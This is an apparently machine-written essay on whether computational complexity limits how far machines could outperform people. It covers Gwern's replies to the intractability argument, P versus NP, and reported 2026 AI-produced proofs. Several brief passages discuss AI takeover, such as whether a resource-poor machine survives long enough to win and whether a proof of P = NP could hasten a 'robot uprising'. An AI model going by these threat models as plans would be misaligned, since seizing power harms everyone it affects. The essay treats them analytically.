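According to the weak form of the intractability argument, machines would have only a small advantage over people, because even a vast amount of extra computing produces only a slightly better plan or forecast. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern raises several separate objections to this argument and claims that any one of them is enough to refute it.

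### Gwern's replies

1. The theorems rarely apply, because they concern exact, fully general methods and the worst case. A machine can approximate, specialize or change the task.
2. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still perform very differently, because one has a better algorithm, faster code or far more hardware.
3. A small gain on a task can bring a large reward. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company with a profit margin of a few percent would gain a lot by removing the last 1–2% of waste from its routes.
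4. Gains accumulate over a long series of decisions.
5. People can copy software. A world-class human Go player needs at least 15 years of training, while a trained Go program can start playing on another computer at once.

The weak form needs all of its premises, so Gwern is right that it fails as a proof if any one of them fails. Its conclusion could still be true for some other reason. Some of the replies do much more than others to show that machines would gain a large advantage.

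The first reply removes the reason to expect a small advantage without giving a reason to expect a large one. Tic-tac-toe, for example, is easy for both people and machines, so neither can have much of an advantage over the other. The second reply is strong when one agent has a better algorithm, but weak when it only has more hardware. Gwern writes that if a machine could handle inputs twice as large, nobody could call the difference slight. But for a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, going from 50 variables to 100 takes about a million billion times as much computing.

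Copying would help most on its own, because it works even if no copy is better than a person at anything. Ten thousand copies of one good engineer could work on ten thousand separate tasks, and Bostrom counts "collective superintelligence" as one of three forms of superintelligence. However, copies need hardware, and they barely help with a single exponential search, where a million copies can handle only about 20 more variables in the same time. They also share weaknesses, so a trick that defeats one may defeat them all. Research is also hard to divide. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a review of many estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time.

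In support of the third reply, Gwern points out that brains already show diminishing returns. A cat has about 760 million neurons, 11 times as many as a mouse, but doesn't seem 11 times as clever. Humans have 86 billion and by some measures are not that much smarter than other animals, yet they have remade the planet. The comparison is loose, partly because large bodies need more neurons. Barak and Edelman also argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that people owe their success more to their ability to pass on knowledge than to individual intelligence. That may be true, but software can pass on knowledge even more easily, since a copy starts with everything the original has learned.

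### A contest at 52 to 48

Suppose two sides compete in many rounds, and the stronger side wins each round with probability 0.52. The side that wins more rounds wins the contest.

| Rounds | Stronger side's average lead | Typical random swing in the lead | Chance that the stronger side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 52% |
| 101 | 4 | 10 | 66% |
| 1,001 | 40 | 32 | 90% |
| 10,001 | 400 | 100 | 99.997% |

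The average lead grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the random swings grow only with the square root of that number, so after enough rounds the side with the advantage is almost certainly ahead.

A player with a larger advantage needs only a few rounds to be almost sure of winning. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen, whose rating peaked at 2882. Under the rating formula, Komodo's expected score against Carlsen is 94% of the points. If it won each game with that probability, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. The comparison is rough because Komodo earned its rating against other programs, but there is little doubt that it would win.

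The calculation for the 52–48 contest depends on several conditions that often fail outside games:

- The rounds must be independent. Suppose a company makes 11,000 decisions in 11 groups of 1,000, and one forecast determines the result of every decision in a group. The contest then has only 11 real rounds, and the stronger side wins it about 55% of the time.
- The stronger side must survive long enough. If each round moves one unit of money, and the stronger side starts with 10 units against 90, it goes bankrupt before it can win everything about 45% of the time. If it stakes all it has on every round, its chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.14%.
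- There must be enough rounds. At one a month, 1,001 rounds take 83 years.
- The edge must last. Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant opponents of a powerful AI are people with AI tools of their own, and such tools could turn 52–48 into 50–50.
- The overall winner must take most of the prize. A company that wins 52% of delivery contracts usually just has 52% of the business.

The second condition matters most for claims about AI taking over the world, because a machine with few resources could lose everything before its advantage made a difference. It matters much less for whether a machine is superintelligent.

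### Small gains in accuracy on long tasks

Gains can also accumulate within a single task. If a machine gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is pᵗ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate the longest task that a machine completes at least half the time, which is about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long.

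When a task has hundreds of steps, halving a machine's error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can manage. A commenter in an online discussion of Gwern's essay doubts that it would matter much if an image classifier with a 1% error rate halved its errors every year. That is probably true if the classifier is only sorting holiday photographs.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but Sinha and colleagues found that for some models they aren't. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models made almost no mistakes on the first turn, but even the best in this test had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. When they inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but models that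 reasoned before answering did not. One of these, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Errors can lead to more errors and cancel the benefit of a small advantage. But the formula can be too pessimistic, because it assumes that a machine never corrects its mistakes.

### Diminishing returns on real tasks

Defenders of the weak form can point to measured diminishing returns. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected decades of records from five fields and found that steady improvement required exponential increases in computing power. A tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go. In weather forecasting, the same increase made three-day temperature forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate.

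In chess, these gains look small in rating points but are large in games won. A player with a 242-point advantage scores about 80%, or four points for every one the opponent gets. A second tenfold increase raises this to about 16 points for every one, which is roughly Komodo's lead over Carlsen. A gain of a third of a degree has no similar effect, although it may be worth a lot to farmers and airlines.

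Better algorithms can also substitute for computing power. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess performance to computing power, but programs and hardware improved over the same decades, which makes their effects hard to separate. They cite a study showing that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a single 1994 computer, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1996.

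Research has diminishing returns. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) compares it to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at the same rate rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

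Thorstad uses these figures to argue against the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. They are good evidence against assuming such growth, but they don't compare researchers working at the same time. A much better researcher would still discover more than a rival working on the same problems. Chips also kept improving for those four decades because companies kept adding researchers, and copying AI researchers could make that much cheaper. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 millionfold between 1972 and 2022, while the intelligence of computers apparently grew far less. That is surely right, though it is unclear what being 33 million times as intelligent would mean.

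If NP-hardness caused low returns to research, research on SAT solvers should have low returns. Erdil and colleagues estimate that for each 1% of growth in research effort, efficiency eventually grows by about 0.8% for the chess program Stockfish, 1.1% for linear programming, which is in P, and 3.5% for SAT solvers.

The SAT figure is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 1.3% to 6.9%. It comes from a count of authors and a rough estimate that solvers doubled in efficiency every two years between 1997 and 2018. It measures speed, not the size of formula a solver can handle. That growth makes solvers about 1,400 times faster, but if each added variable doubles the work, they can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. On formulas with more structure, the same speedup can add far more variables.

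### Goals limited by experiments or chaos

Some goals require information that thinking alone cannot provide. A commenter on Gwern's essay gives the example of particle physics, where progress has to wait for people to build accelerators. Suppose a drug takes four years of design and analysis and six years of trials. A machine that finished the design and analysis in an afternoon would still need six years for the trials.

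Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* criticizes a book whose authors guess that a superintelligence could learn to design new life forms from DNA in under a week. The book also argues that AI models are too complex for their makers to control reliably, and the review suggests that this complexity is a reason to doubt the guess.

A better thinker could still choose better experiments. In a discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI*, one commenter notes that machine learning already lets researchers in drug development and materials science run fewer experiments. The machine in the example can't shorten a six-year trial, but it might avoid starting several that would fail. How much this helps depends on how much it can learn from existing data, which varies by field.

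Chaos also limits forecasting, because tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only 20 days. Barak and Edelman expect economies and politics to behave similarly. They conclude that AI would be much more useful as an engineer, whose work others can check soon after it is done, than as a chief executive who sets a strategy for the next decade.

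The supporting evidence is weaker than this reasoning. In Swedish army tests, men who became heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored 1.2 above. But the average score in a job doesn't measure how much a higher score helps someone do that job. In the same data, heads of larger companies scored higher than heads of smaller ones.

An agent can often do without a long forecast by acting, observing the result and adjusting, as a sailor does without predicting every gust. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay points out that a machine also needs only one long-term strategy that works, not an advantage in all of them. Still, Barak and Edelman's argument is a good reason to doubt that intelligence brings equal gains everywhere. It isn't an argument against superintelligence, since they assume for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform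 people in many fields.

### Complexity as a rough guide

Some of Gwern's readers object that the essay goes too far in dismissing complexity theory. Computers sort long lists easily, as the theory suggests, and exact simulations of large quantum systems are as hard in practice as theorists expect. There are exceptions, but NP-hardness is some reason to expect that a problem will be hard to solve in practice, especially if the hardness extends to typical instances and approximate answers.

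This objection is fair, and it counts against the claim in *10 quick takes about AGI* that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do. But a problem's difficulty doesn't determine how far apart two solvers will be; a difficult exam, for example, can separate students more than an easy one.

Another commenter argues that a single hard problem could block a project. That is true if the project can't avoid the problem. For example, a plan that requires breaking a secure code fails however good the rest of it is, unless someone steals the key. But people have designed engines and computer chips without searching every possible design, which is some evidence that engineering projects can usually avoid such problems.

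### Limits that don't depend on P ≠ NP

Most of these limits would remain if P equalled NP. Even with a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, drug trials would take just as long and small errors in weather measurements would grow just as quickly. The arithmetic of the 52–48 contest would not change either. The measured returns in chess come from particular programs on a board of fixed size, so they don't follow from P ≠ NP.

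P ≠ NP adds only that no algorithm can solve hard search problems exactly, quickly and in every case. Experiments, chaos and measured returns are better grounds for the weak form, but they are much stronger for medicine and long-range politics than for software and mathematics, where a computer can often check a result in seconds.

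## What a machine could do if P equalled NP

The intractability argument treats P ≠ NP as an obstacle to superintelligence. Suppose instead that P = NP and that someone has an algorithm fast enough to use. According to *Things We Did Not Know How to Compute* (2023), AI could then solve almost any difficult problem with verifiable answers and would be "immensely powerful". This is probably right, but programs can't verify everything that people want from an intelligent machine.

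### Gödel's letter

In March 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann to ask his opinion on one of the earliest versions of the P versus NP question (*Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, 1956). The letter came to light only around 1989, according to *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* (Urquhart, 2014), long after Cook and Karp had developed the theory of NP-completeness.

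Gödel imagined a machine that takes a formula and a number n and decides whether the formula has a proof n symbols long. Trying every possible proof takes exponential time. If the best machine needed only about n or n² steps, Gödel wrote, it could replace all of a mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions, except for the choice of axioms. The mathematician would pick an n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the question.

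Gödel thought such a machine might well exist, because nobody could show that the task needed more than about n steps, and mathematicians had found equally large savings on other problems. He wondered whether similar savings were possible in testing whether a number is prime. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a polynomial-time algorithm for primality testing. Nobody has found one for Gödel's own problem, which is NP-complete.

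Aaronson made a broader claim in a 2006 blog post, *Reasons to believe*. If P = NP, he wrote, "everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart", and everyone who could follow a step-by-step argument would be Gauss. He offered this as a reason to believe P ≠ NP. When a reader asked whether finding a clique in a network was as rich as creativity in general, Aaronson replied that it is as rich as any creativity whose results a computer can quickly check, and that Mozart was "a tougher sell" than Gauss.

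### Finding proofs

Suppose a mathematician has written a statement in a formal language such as Lean and wants a proof of at most a million symbols. Since a computer can quickly check a proposed proof, the question "Is there such a proof that begins with these symbols?" is in NP. If P = NP, a program can answer it quickly. The mathematician first asks whether such a proof exists. If it does, the program works out the first symbol, then the second, and so on. With an alphabet of 64 symbols, six yes-or-no questions can identify each symbol, so about six million produce the whole proof.

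If the program finds no proof within the length limit, the mathematician knows that any proof must be longer, and can look for a proof that the statement is false. If that search also fails, the question remains open. The statement might have a very long proof, or the axioms might not settle it. The program also doesn't choose which statements are worth proving.

P versus NP is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. *P ?= NP* (Aaronson, 2017) explains that a practical algorithm for P = NP could solve the other six, if their formal proofs were no longer than about a trillion symbols. The algorithm's running time would depend on its exponent and the length of the proof. On a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, an algorithm that takes n³ steps would answer each question about a million-symbol proof in one second, and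 the six million questions needed for all six problems in about ten weeks. For a trillion-symbol proof, it would take 32 billion years to answer one question.

### Learning from the smallest circuit

P = NP would also make it easy to find simple explanations of data. A *circuit* is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, and circuits can perform any computation on inputs of a fixed size. Suppose we have a collection of photographs, each labeled as containing a cat or not. The question "Is there a circuit with at most k gates that labels every photograph correctly?" is in NP, because a computer can check a proposed circuit by running it on the photographs. With a fast algorithm for such questions, we could find the smallest circuit that fits. If some of the labels were wrong, we could ask for the smallest circuit that agrees with 95% of them.

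Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1987 that a rule much shorter than the data it fits will usually predict new data well. Their theorem is a version of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better.

For example, suppose we find a circuit that takes 10,000 bits to describe and fits 700,000 randomly chosen examples. The probability that a circuit that is wrong on at least 1% of all cases fits every example is at most 0.99⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰⁵⁵. Only about 10³⁰¹⁰ circuits have descriptions that short, so the probability that any of the bad ones fits every example is less than 10⁻⁴⁴. Our circuit is therefore almost certainly right on more than 99% of new cases.

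Fortnow wrote in *The Status of the P Versus NP Problem* that learning this way would give near-perfect vision and translation. Aaronson suggested in 2005 that we might get rich on Wall Street or generate a 38th Shakespeare play by studying the smallest circuits that output stock market records or Shakespeare's works. He cited Eric Baum's view that much of what we call insight is finding short descriptions of what we perceive. Aaronson wrote that we "would be almost like gods" if we could always find the shortest description.

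The theorem supports Fortnow's examples better than Aaronson's. It applies only when a small circuit fits the data and new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Both conditions are plausible for photographs and sentences. The second is harder to meet for stock prices, because traders who acted on the predictions would change the prices. The theorem doesn't imply that a circuit that prints 37 plays could produce another one.

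If P equalled NP, machine learning would be more powerful than it is today. A *pseudorandom generator* turns a short secret number, or seed, into a long string of bits that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) proves that any efficient model that predicts these bits at least as well as coin-tossing does must be almost identical to coin-tossing. If P = NP, a learner could find the seed and predict every bit. Fortnow suggests that today's models succeed partly because they treat whatever they can't work out as chance.

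### Levin's universal search

If P = NP, we already know a polynomial-time algorithm for finding solutions to 3-SAT formulas. Leonid Levin described it in 1973. It runs all possible computer programs until one produces a solution.

In round t, the search runs each of the first t programs for t steps. Whenever a program outputs a setting of the variables, the search checks whether that setting satisfies the formula, and stops if it does. Most of the programs are useless, but the search can quickly reject their wrong answers. If P = NP, some program on the list finds solutions in polynomial time, and running the others alongside it raises the total time only by a polynomial factor.

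A more efficient version gives a program of b bits about 1/2ᵇ of the computing time, so shorter programs get more. Suppose the fast program is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text. The search then takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, times as long as running that program alone. This factor is the same for every formula, so the running time still counts as polynomial. A real SAT solver has thousands of lines of code, which would make the factor far larger.

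Levin's search also runs forever on a formula that has no solution. A comment on Aaronson's post describes a more elaborate algorithm that would also recognize such formulas in polynomial time if P = NP, apart from a finite number of mistakes.

Anyone could run Levin's search today, so P equalling NP would not by itself make any machine more capable. A machine would need an algorithm that was fast in practice.

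### Tasks without a reliable checker

Even a fast algorithm would automate only creativity "whose fruits can quickly be verified by computer programs", as Aaronson put it in 2017. A program can check a proof or a chip layout, but nobody knows how to write one that recognizes a good novel. Aaronson suggests that P = NP might help with this by letting us train a neural network on the artistic preferences of hundreds of experts. He adds that how well the network would judge art is not a mathematical question.

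A program trained to judge writing could work well on books by people and still work badly when used to search for new text. A page of 3,000 characters, drawn from 30 letters and punctuation marks, can be filled in about 10⁴⁴³¹ ways. If English carries about one bit of information per character, as Claude Shannon's experiments suggested, only about 10⁹⁰⁰ of those pages are ordinary English. If the program wrongly accepts just one in a trillion of the others, it accepts more than 10³⁵⁰⁰ pages of nonsense for every possible page of English. An algorithm that looks for any page the program accepts will very probably return nonsense.

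The theorem about short rules doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to texts from the same source as the ones the experts judged. One could restrict the search to pages a person might plausibly write, but that requires another learned model, which can also make mistakes.

The same problem affects Fortnow's suggestion that a program could learn to recognize proofs as they appear in journals and then search for proofs of under 100 pages. The search might find text that reads like a proof but contains mistakes. Mathematicians can at least ask for a formal version and have a computer check it, but novelists have no equivalent check.

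It is hard to check whether a policy is wise because its effects take years to appear. If a government had an accurate simulation of the economy, P = NP would let it find the policy that works best in the simulation. If the simulation were inaccurate, the government might find a policy that works there only because of the simulation's errors. Similarly, a computer can check whether an investment strategy would have made money over the past 50 years, but not whether it will make money next year.

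A solver also can't make up for missing data. If medical records include only adults, many circuits may fit the records perfectly but make different predictions for children. The smallest circuit's predictions might happen to be right, but someone would have to treat some children to find out.

### Games and long plans

If P = NP, some problems that seem to lie outside NP would be easy. Suppose an airline wants a timetable that will be profitable whatever timetable its rival publishes in response. Checking a proposed timetable seems to require a search through all the rival's possible replies. But if P = NP, the check can be done quickly, so the airline's problem is in NP and therefore also easy to solve. The same reasoning works if the two airlines take more turns, as long as the number of turns is fixed.

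The number of steps rises quickly with each added layer of search, though. If the algorithm for NP problems takes n² steps, a problem with two layers of search takes about n⁴ and one with three takes about n⁸. With ten layers, the exponent is 1,024.

Even if P equalled NP, chess on boards of any size, with no fixed number of turns, would stay outside P. Planning in general is PSPACE-complete, so it might also remain hard. These limits probably wouldn't matter much in practice. A computer can check a million-step plan by simulating each step, so P = NP would make such plans easy to find if the simulation were reliable.

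In mathematics, programming and chip design, a machine with a fast algorithm for NP problems would probably far exceed people immediately. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also requires it to exceed them in nearly every other field, including those where no program can check the results. In those fields the machine would depend on what it could learn from data, but it could learn much more from the same data than current systems do. A practical algorithm would therefore very likely be enough to build a superintelligence, but P = NP doesn't guarantee that a practical algorithm exists.

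### Optiland

Fortnow has argued for several years that AI is delivering most of the benefits of P = NP without a fast algorithm for all NP problems. He calls this situation *Optiland*, where people can solve the NP problems that matter to them and still have secure codes. The name refers to five possible worlds that the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995, which Computational Complexity (2020) summarizes. In Algorithmica, P = NP or something close to it holds. In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. In Pessiland, NP problems are hard on average, but there are no secure codes. The other two worlds, Minicrypt and Cryptomania, have secure codes.

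In his 2009 survey, Fortnow listed the benefits a practical algorithm for P = NP would bring. The table compares some of them with the situation in December 2026.

| Benefit of P = NP | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Near-perfect vision and translation | Phones do both well, with some mistakes |
| Optimal schedules for transport and factories | Often very good schedules, usually without proof that they are the best |
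| Much better forecasts of weather and earthquakes | Better weather forecasts, but earthquake alerts on phones only detect shaking that has already begun |
| A proof of any theorem that has one under 100 pages | AI finds many new proofs but fails on most of the open problems it tries |

The forecasts may not belong on the list, because weather is chaotic and nobody knows whether the available data are enough to predict earthquakes.

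By Impagliazzo's definitions, Optiland looks impossible. Breaking a code is an NP problem, so if NP problems were easy on average, codes would be easy to break. Computational Complexity's *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024) resolves the conflict by noting that the problems people meet in practice are not average ones. Researchers who work on SAT solvers had suggested to Fortnow that the hard problems are the ones designed to be hard, but he didn't know how to state this mathematically. In Computational Complexity's *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* (2025), he offers a tentative explanation. Machine learning works by compressing data, which removes the randomness and leaves the structure. An encrypted message looks completely random, so machine learning has no structure to find in it.

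One reader of the 2024 post objected that SAT solvers often fail in practice but people rarely publish the failures. This is a fair warning against judging progress by a list of successes.

Fortnow has underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a 2022 article he wrote that AI was a long way from his "dream task" of taking one of his papers, filling in the details of its informal proofs and verifying them. In November 2026 he admitted in Computational Complexity that he had not imagined AI models would find the proofs themselves in less than five years. In June 2026 his *Respect the P v NP Problem* had described a "huge chasm" between the kind of problem AI had solved and the Clay problems. By early December, AI had helped to settle two of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids and the Riemann hypothesis.

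### What only P = NP would give

One answer to Fortnow's question about what P = NP could still add, apart from codebreaking, is that a failed search would show that no solution of the chosen size exists. When an AI model fails to prove a theorem, we don't learn whether a proof exists. An efficient algorithm for NP problems would either find a proof up to a chosen length or establish that there isn't one. An engineer could likewise learn that no smaller circuit can do a given job. Current methods can sometimes establish that no solution exists, but if P ≠ NP, there may not always be short evidence for it.

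Aaronson gave another answer in 2017, before Fortnow asked the question. He argued that our experience is biased because we don't try search problems we think are hopeless. One of his examples was searching for a formal proof, up to a billion lines long, of the Riemann hypothesis. AI has since helped to prove the hypothesis without P = NP, which supports Fortnow.

Aaronson's other example was a 10-megabyte program that could reproduce most of the content of Wikipedia in a reasonable time. He thought such a program might have to contain many of the principles of human intelligence. The Hutter Prize is a contest to compress one gigabyte of text, a small part of Wikipedia, without losing anything, and the record in 2024 was about 110 megabytes. Aaronson's program would not have to preserve the exact wording, so its task would be easier in that respect. Nobody knows whether such a program exists,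 but if P = NP, a practical algorithm could find one or show that there is none. Its small size might also make it easier to study than today's much larger models.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) credits Gil Kalai with the idea that an efficient program that can pass for a person in conversation might exist but be intractable to find. Current models hold fluent conversations, so developers have found programs of roughly this kind, but they may still be missing much smaller or more capable ones.

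In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Fortnow writes that he would prefer a world where P = NP and the algorithm is efficient. He expects it to speed up progress, including cures for diseases, "without the angst of LLMs that might rise up against us". An algorithm that only answers the questions people give it would be less worrying than an AI agent with goals of its own, but people could use the algorithm to train far more capable agents. Aaronson thinks that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising, though it wouldn't guarantee one.

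## What a proof either way would change

A proof that settled P versus NP would not by itself change what any machine can do. Existing programs would still solve the formulas they could solve before and fail on the others. A machine's abilities depend on which algorithms it has and how hard its typical tasks are. The difference between typical and worst-case difficulty matters most in cryptography, where a code is useless if only its rarest messages are hard to read.

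### Three barriers to a proof

One way to prove P ≠ NP would be to show that some problem in NP needs circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose size grows faster than any polynomial. Theorists are far from showing this. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) notes that the best lower bounds for general circuits are only a little above three gates per input bit. For an input of 1,000 bits, that rules out circuits with up to about 3,000 gates.

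Theorists have also proved that some broad kinds of argument can't work:

1. *Relativization* (Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay, 1975): an argument can't settle the question if it would still hold when every computer could consult the same outside source of answers, because P equals NP with some such sources and not with others.
2. *Natural proofs* (Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich, 1994): if strong cryptography exists, no proof can rely on an easily recognized property that most functions have and functions with small circuits lack, because that property would also break the cryptography.
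3. *Algebrization* (Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson, 2008): the first barrier also blocks arguments that turn formulas into polynomials, a technique that had got around it on other questions.

### The proof of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI model's proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number.

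To compute the *permanent* of an n × n table, we choose one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, multiply them, and add up the products from all such choices. The *determinant* is the same except that we subtract half of the products. If the rows of a 2 × 2 table are a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. A 20 × 20 table has more than two billion billion products.

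The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. Adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant, so a program can turn entries into zeros until only one product is left, which takes about n³ steps for an n × n matrix. Doing this can change the permanent, and the best known methods for computing the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps. Suppose the rows are workers, the columns are jobs, and an entry is 1 if the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise. The permanent is then the number of ways to give every worker a different job. Valiant showed that computing it is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

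*VP* is, roughly, the class of polynomials that one can compute with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. It includes the determinant. The permanent is among the hardest members of a larger class, *VNP*, so VP ≠ VNP means that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough for the permanent. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number must be at least

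2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c above zero. Aaronson reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which makes it slightly weaker.

If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, Anthropic's bound equals n raised to the cube root of log n. For a table with 256 rows, this is n², only the number of entries in the table. The bound reaches n³ at 134 million rows and n¹⁰ at 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. The exponent eventually exceeds every fixed number, as the conjecture requires, but the bound is far below the 2ⁿ steps of the best known methods.

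Both proofs end with diagonalization, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson thinks this is how they avoid the natural proofs barrier.

VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply P ≠ NP, because it only covers computations that add and multiply. An ordinary program can also read the individual digits of a number and use them to choose its next step. The theorem also doesn't cover arithmetic that only tracks whether numbers are odd or even. In that arithmetic, we can compute the determinant instead of the permanent, because the two are always both odd or both even. For a 2×2 matrix, they are ad − bc and ad + bc, which differ by the even number 2bc.

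Fortnow gives another reason to think that ordinary circuits are harder to analyse. A program can test whether an algebraic circuit always outputs zero by feeding it random numbers. But it is NP-complete to decide whether a circuit with just two layers of AND and OR gates can ever output true. Even the closest equivalent of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary circuits would be about counting solutions with circuits of limited depth, and the new theorem doesn't imply that either.

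Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% when the exponential time hypothesis was refuted. He raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

### Forecasts of a proof

Two days after the proofs appeared, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". His main reason was another OpenAI result. The school method for multiplying two n × n tables takes about n³ steps, and researchers had been lowering the exponent since the 1960s. An OpenAI model proved that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. Many theorists had expected it to be 2, and nobody had proved it was higher. Aaronson had never expected proving a higher exponent to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The same evening, OpenAI released matching upper and lower bounds for the Fourier transform, a standard tool for splitting signals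 into frequencies.

Fortnow had seen these results when he wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* and still expected no proof in his lifetime. He argues that we don't understand computation well enough. We can't explain why neural networks are so powerful, yet a proof would have to show that every possible setting of a network's weights fails on a problem like Clique. He likens using language models to work on P versus NP to having many cavemen cooperate on a trip to the moon.

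A commenter named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow would need to be confident that people could not settle the question in centuries. Patrick cited the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, which mathematicians eventually proved even though it also required ruling out infinitely many possibilities and must once have looked hopeless.

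Fortnow is probably right about how much is missing. The results that changed Aaronson's mind all count arithmetic operations, and Fortnow points out that VP ≠ VNP provides no technique for general computation. But it is hard to base a forecast for a whole lifetime on that. The AI proofs of 2026 included some that specialists had expected to take decades, and Fortnow has underestimated AI's progress in mathematics before. Aaronson calls his own forecast a feeling and gives no date for it.

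AI agents are working on P versus NP in at least one public project, a website that the design-tool company Brilliant has run since 22 November. The agents check every step in Lean. Maier reports that after about 20 hours, 117 agents had produced 457 checked lemmas. A typical one shows that a certain kind of wire in a smallest possible circuit can feed at most two gates. None of the site's research programs had reached any of its milestones, and the number of lemmas is a poor measure of how much of the problem remains.

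### What would follow from each answer

A proof of P ≠ NP would confirm what engineers already assume, and SAT solvers would run as fast as they do now. It would make the fourth premise of the intractability argument certain, but the argument would still depend on the assumption that planning and design require exact answers to the worst cases.

A bound like the one for the permanent would prove P ≠ NP, but would not show that 3-SAT is hard at realistic sizes. The methods in the proof might be more useful than the answer, especially if they led to theorems about typical instances.

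A proof of P = NP might not provide a usable algorithm, in which case machines could do nothing new until someone found one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at NIST, the US standards agency, as saying that after such a proof almost all cryptography would be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

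Only a fast algorithm would change what machines can do, and it would change it enormously. Fortnow regards the loss of cryptography as a short-term problem compared with the benefits. Gasarch, his co-blogger, commented that civilization would first have to get through a period of broken codes, and doubted that it would do so in good shape. The agents on Brilliant's website are also looking for a fast algorithm, and the site has a rule to withhold any they find for security reasons.

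### Average-case hardness and one-way functions

A proof that P ≠ NP would show only that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case. Encryption requires more, because users pick their keys at random and almost every key has to be safe. Finding the key must therefore be hard on average, meaning that efficient algorithms fail on nearly all instances produced by the users' random choices.

The people using the code also need to know the answers to the hard instances, so they need a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplication seems to be one. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in well under a millisecond, but nobody has publicly shown how to recover two such randomly chosen primes from their product. If P = NP, there are no one-way functions, because a program can quickly check a proposed input by computing the function.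 Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP would guarantee one.

An early code shows how a hard problem can fail to protect a message. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a code on *subset sum*, the NP-complete problem of finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. Here is a tiny version:

1. The receiver secretly picks the numbers 2, 3, 7 and 14, each larger than the sum of those before it. Subset sum is easy for such a list. To reach 23, we must use 14, since the others add up to only 12. That leaves 9, so we must use 7, and then 2.
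2. The receiver disguises the list by multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder after division by 31. The result is 3, 20, 26 and 21, which the receiver publishes.
3. To send the bits 1011, the sender adds the first, third and fourth published numbers and sends the total, 50.
4. The receiver multiplies 50 by 11, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and takes the remainder after division by 31. This gives 23, and the easy list gives back 1011.

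In 1982 Adi Shamir found an efficient way to break the basic Merkle-Hellman cryptosystem by recovering a suitable multiplier and divisor from its published list of numbers. To an eavesdropper with a list of a hundred large numbers, decoding a message looks like subset sum, an NP-complete problem. Subset sum is still NP-complete, but the disguised lists used in the cryptosystem were not among its hard instances.

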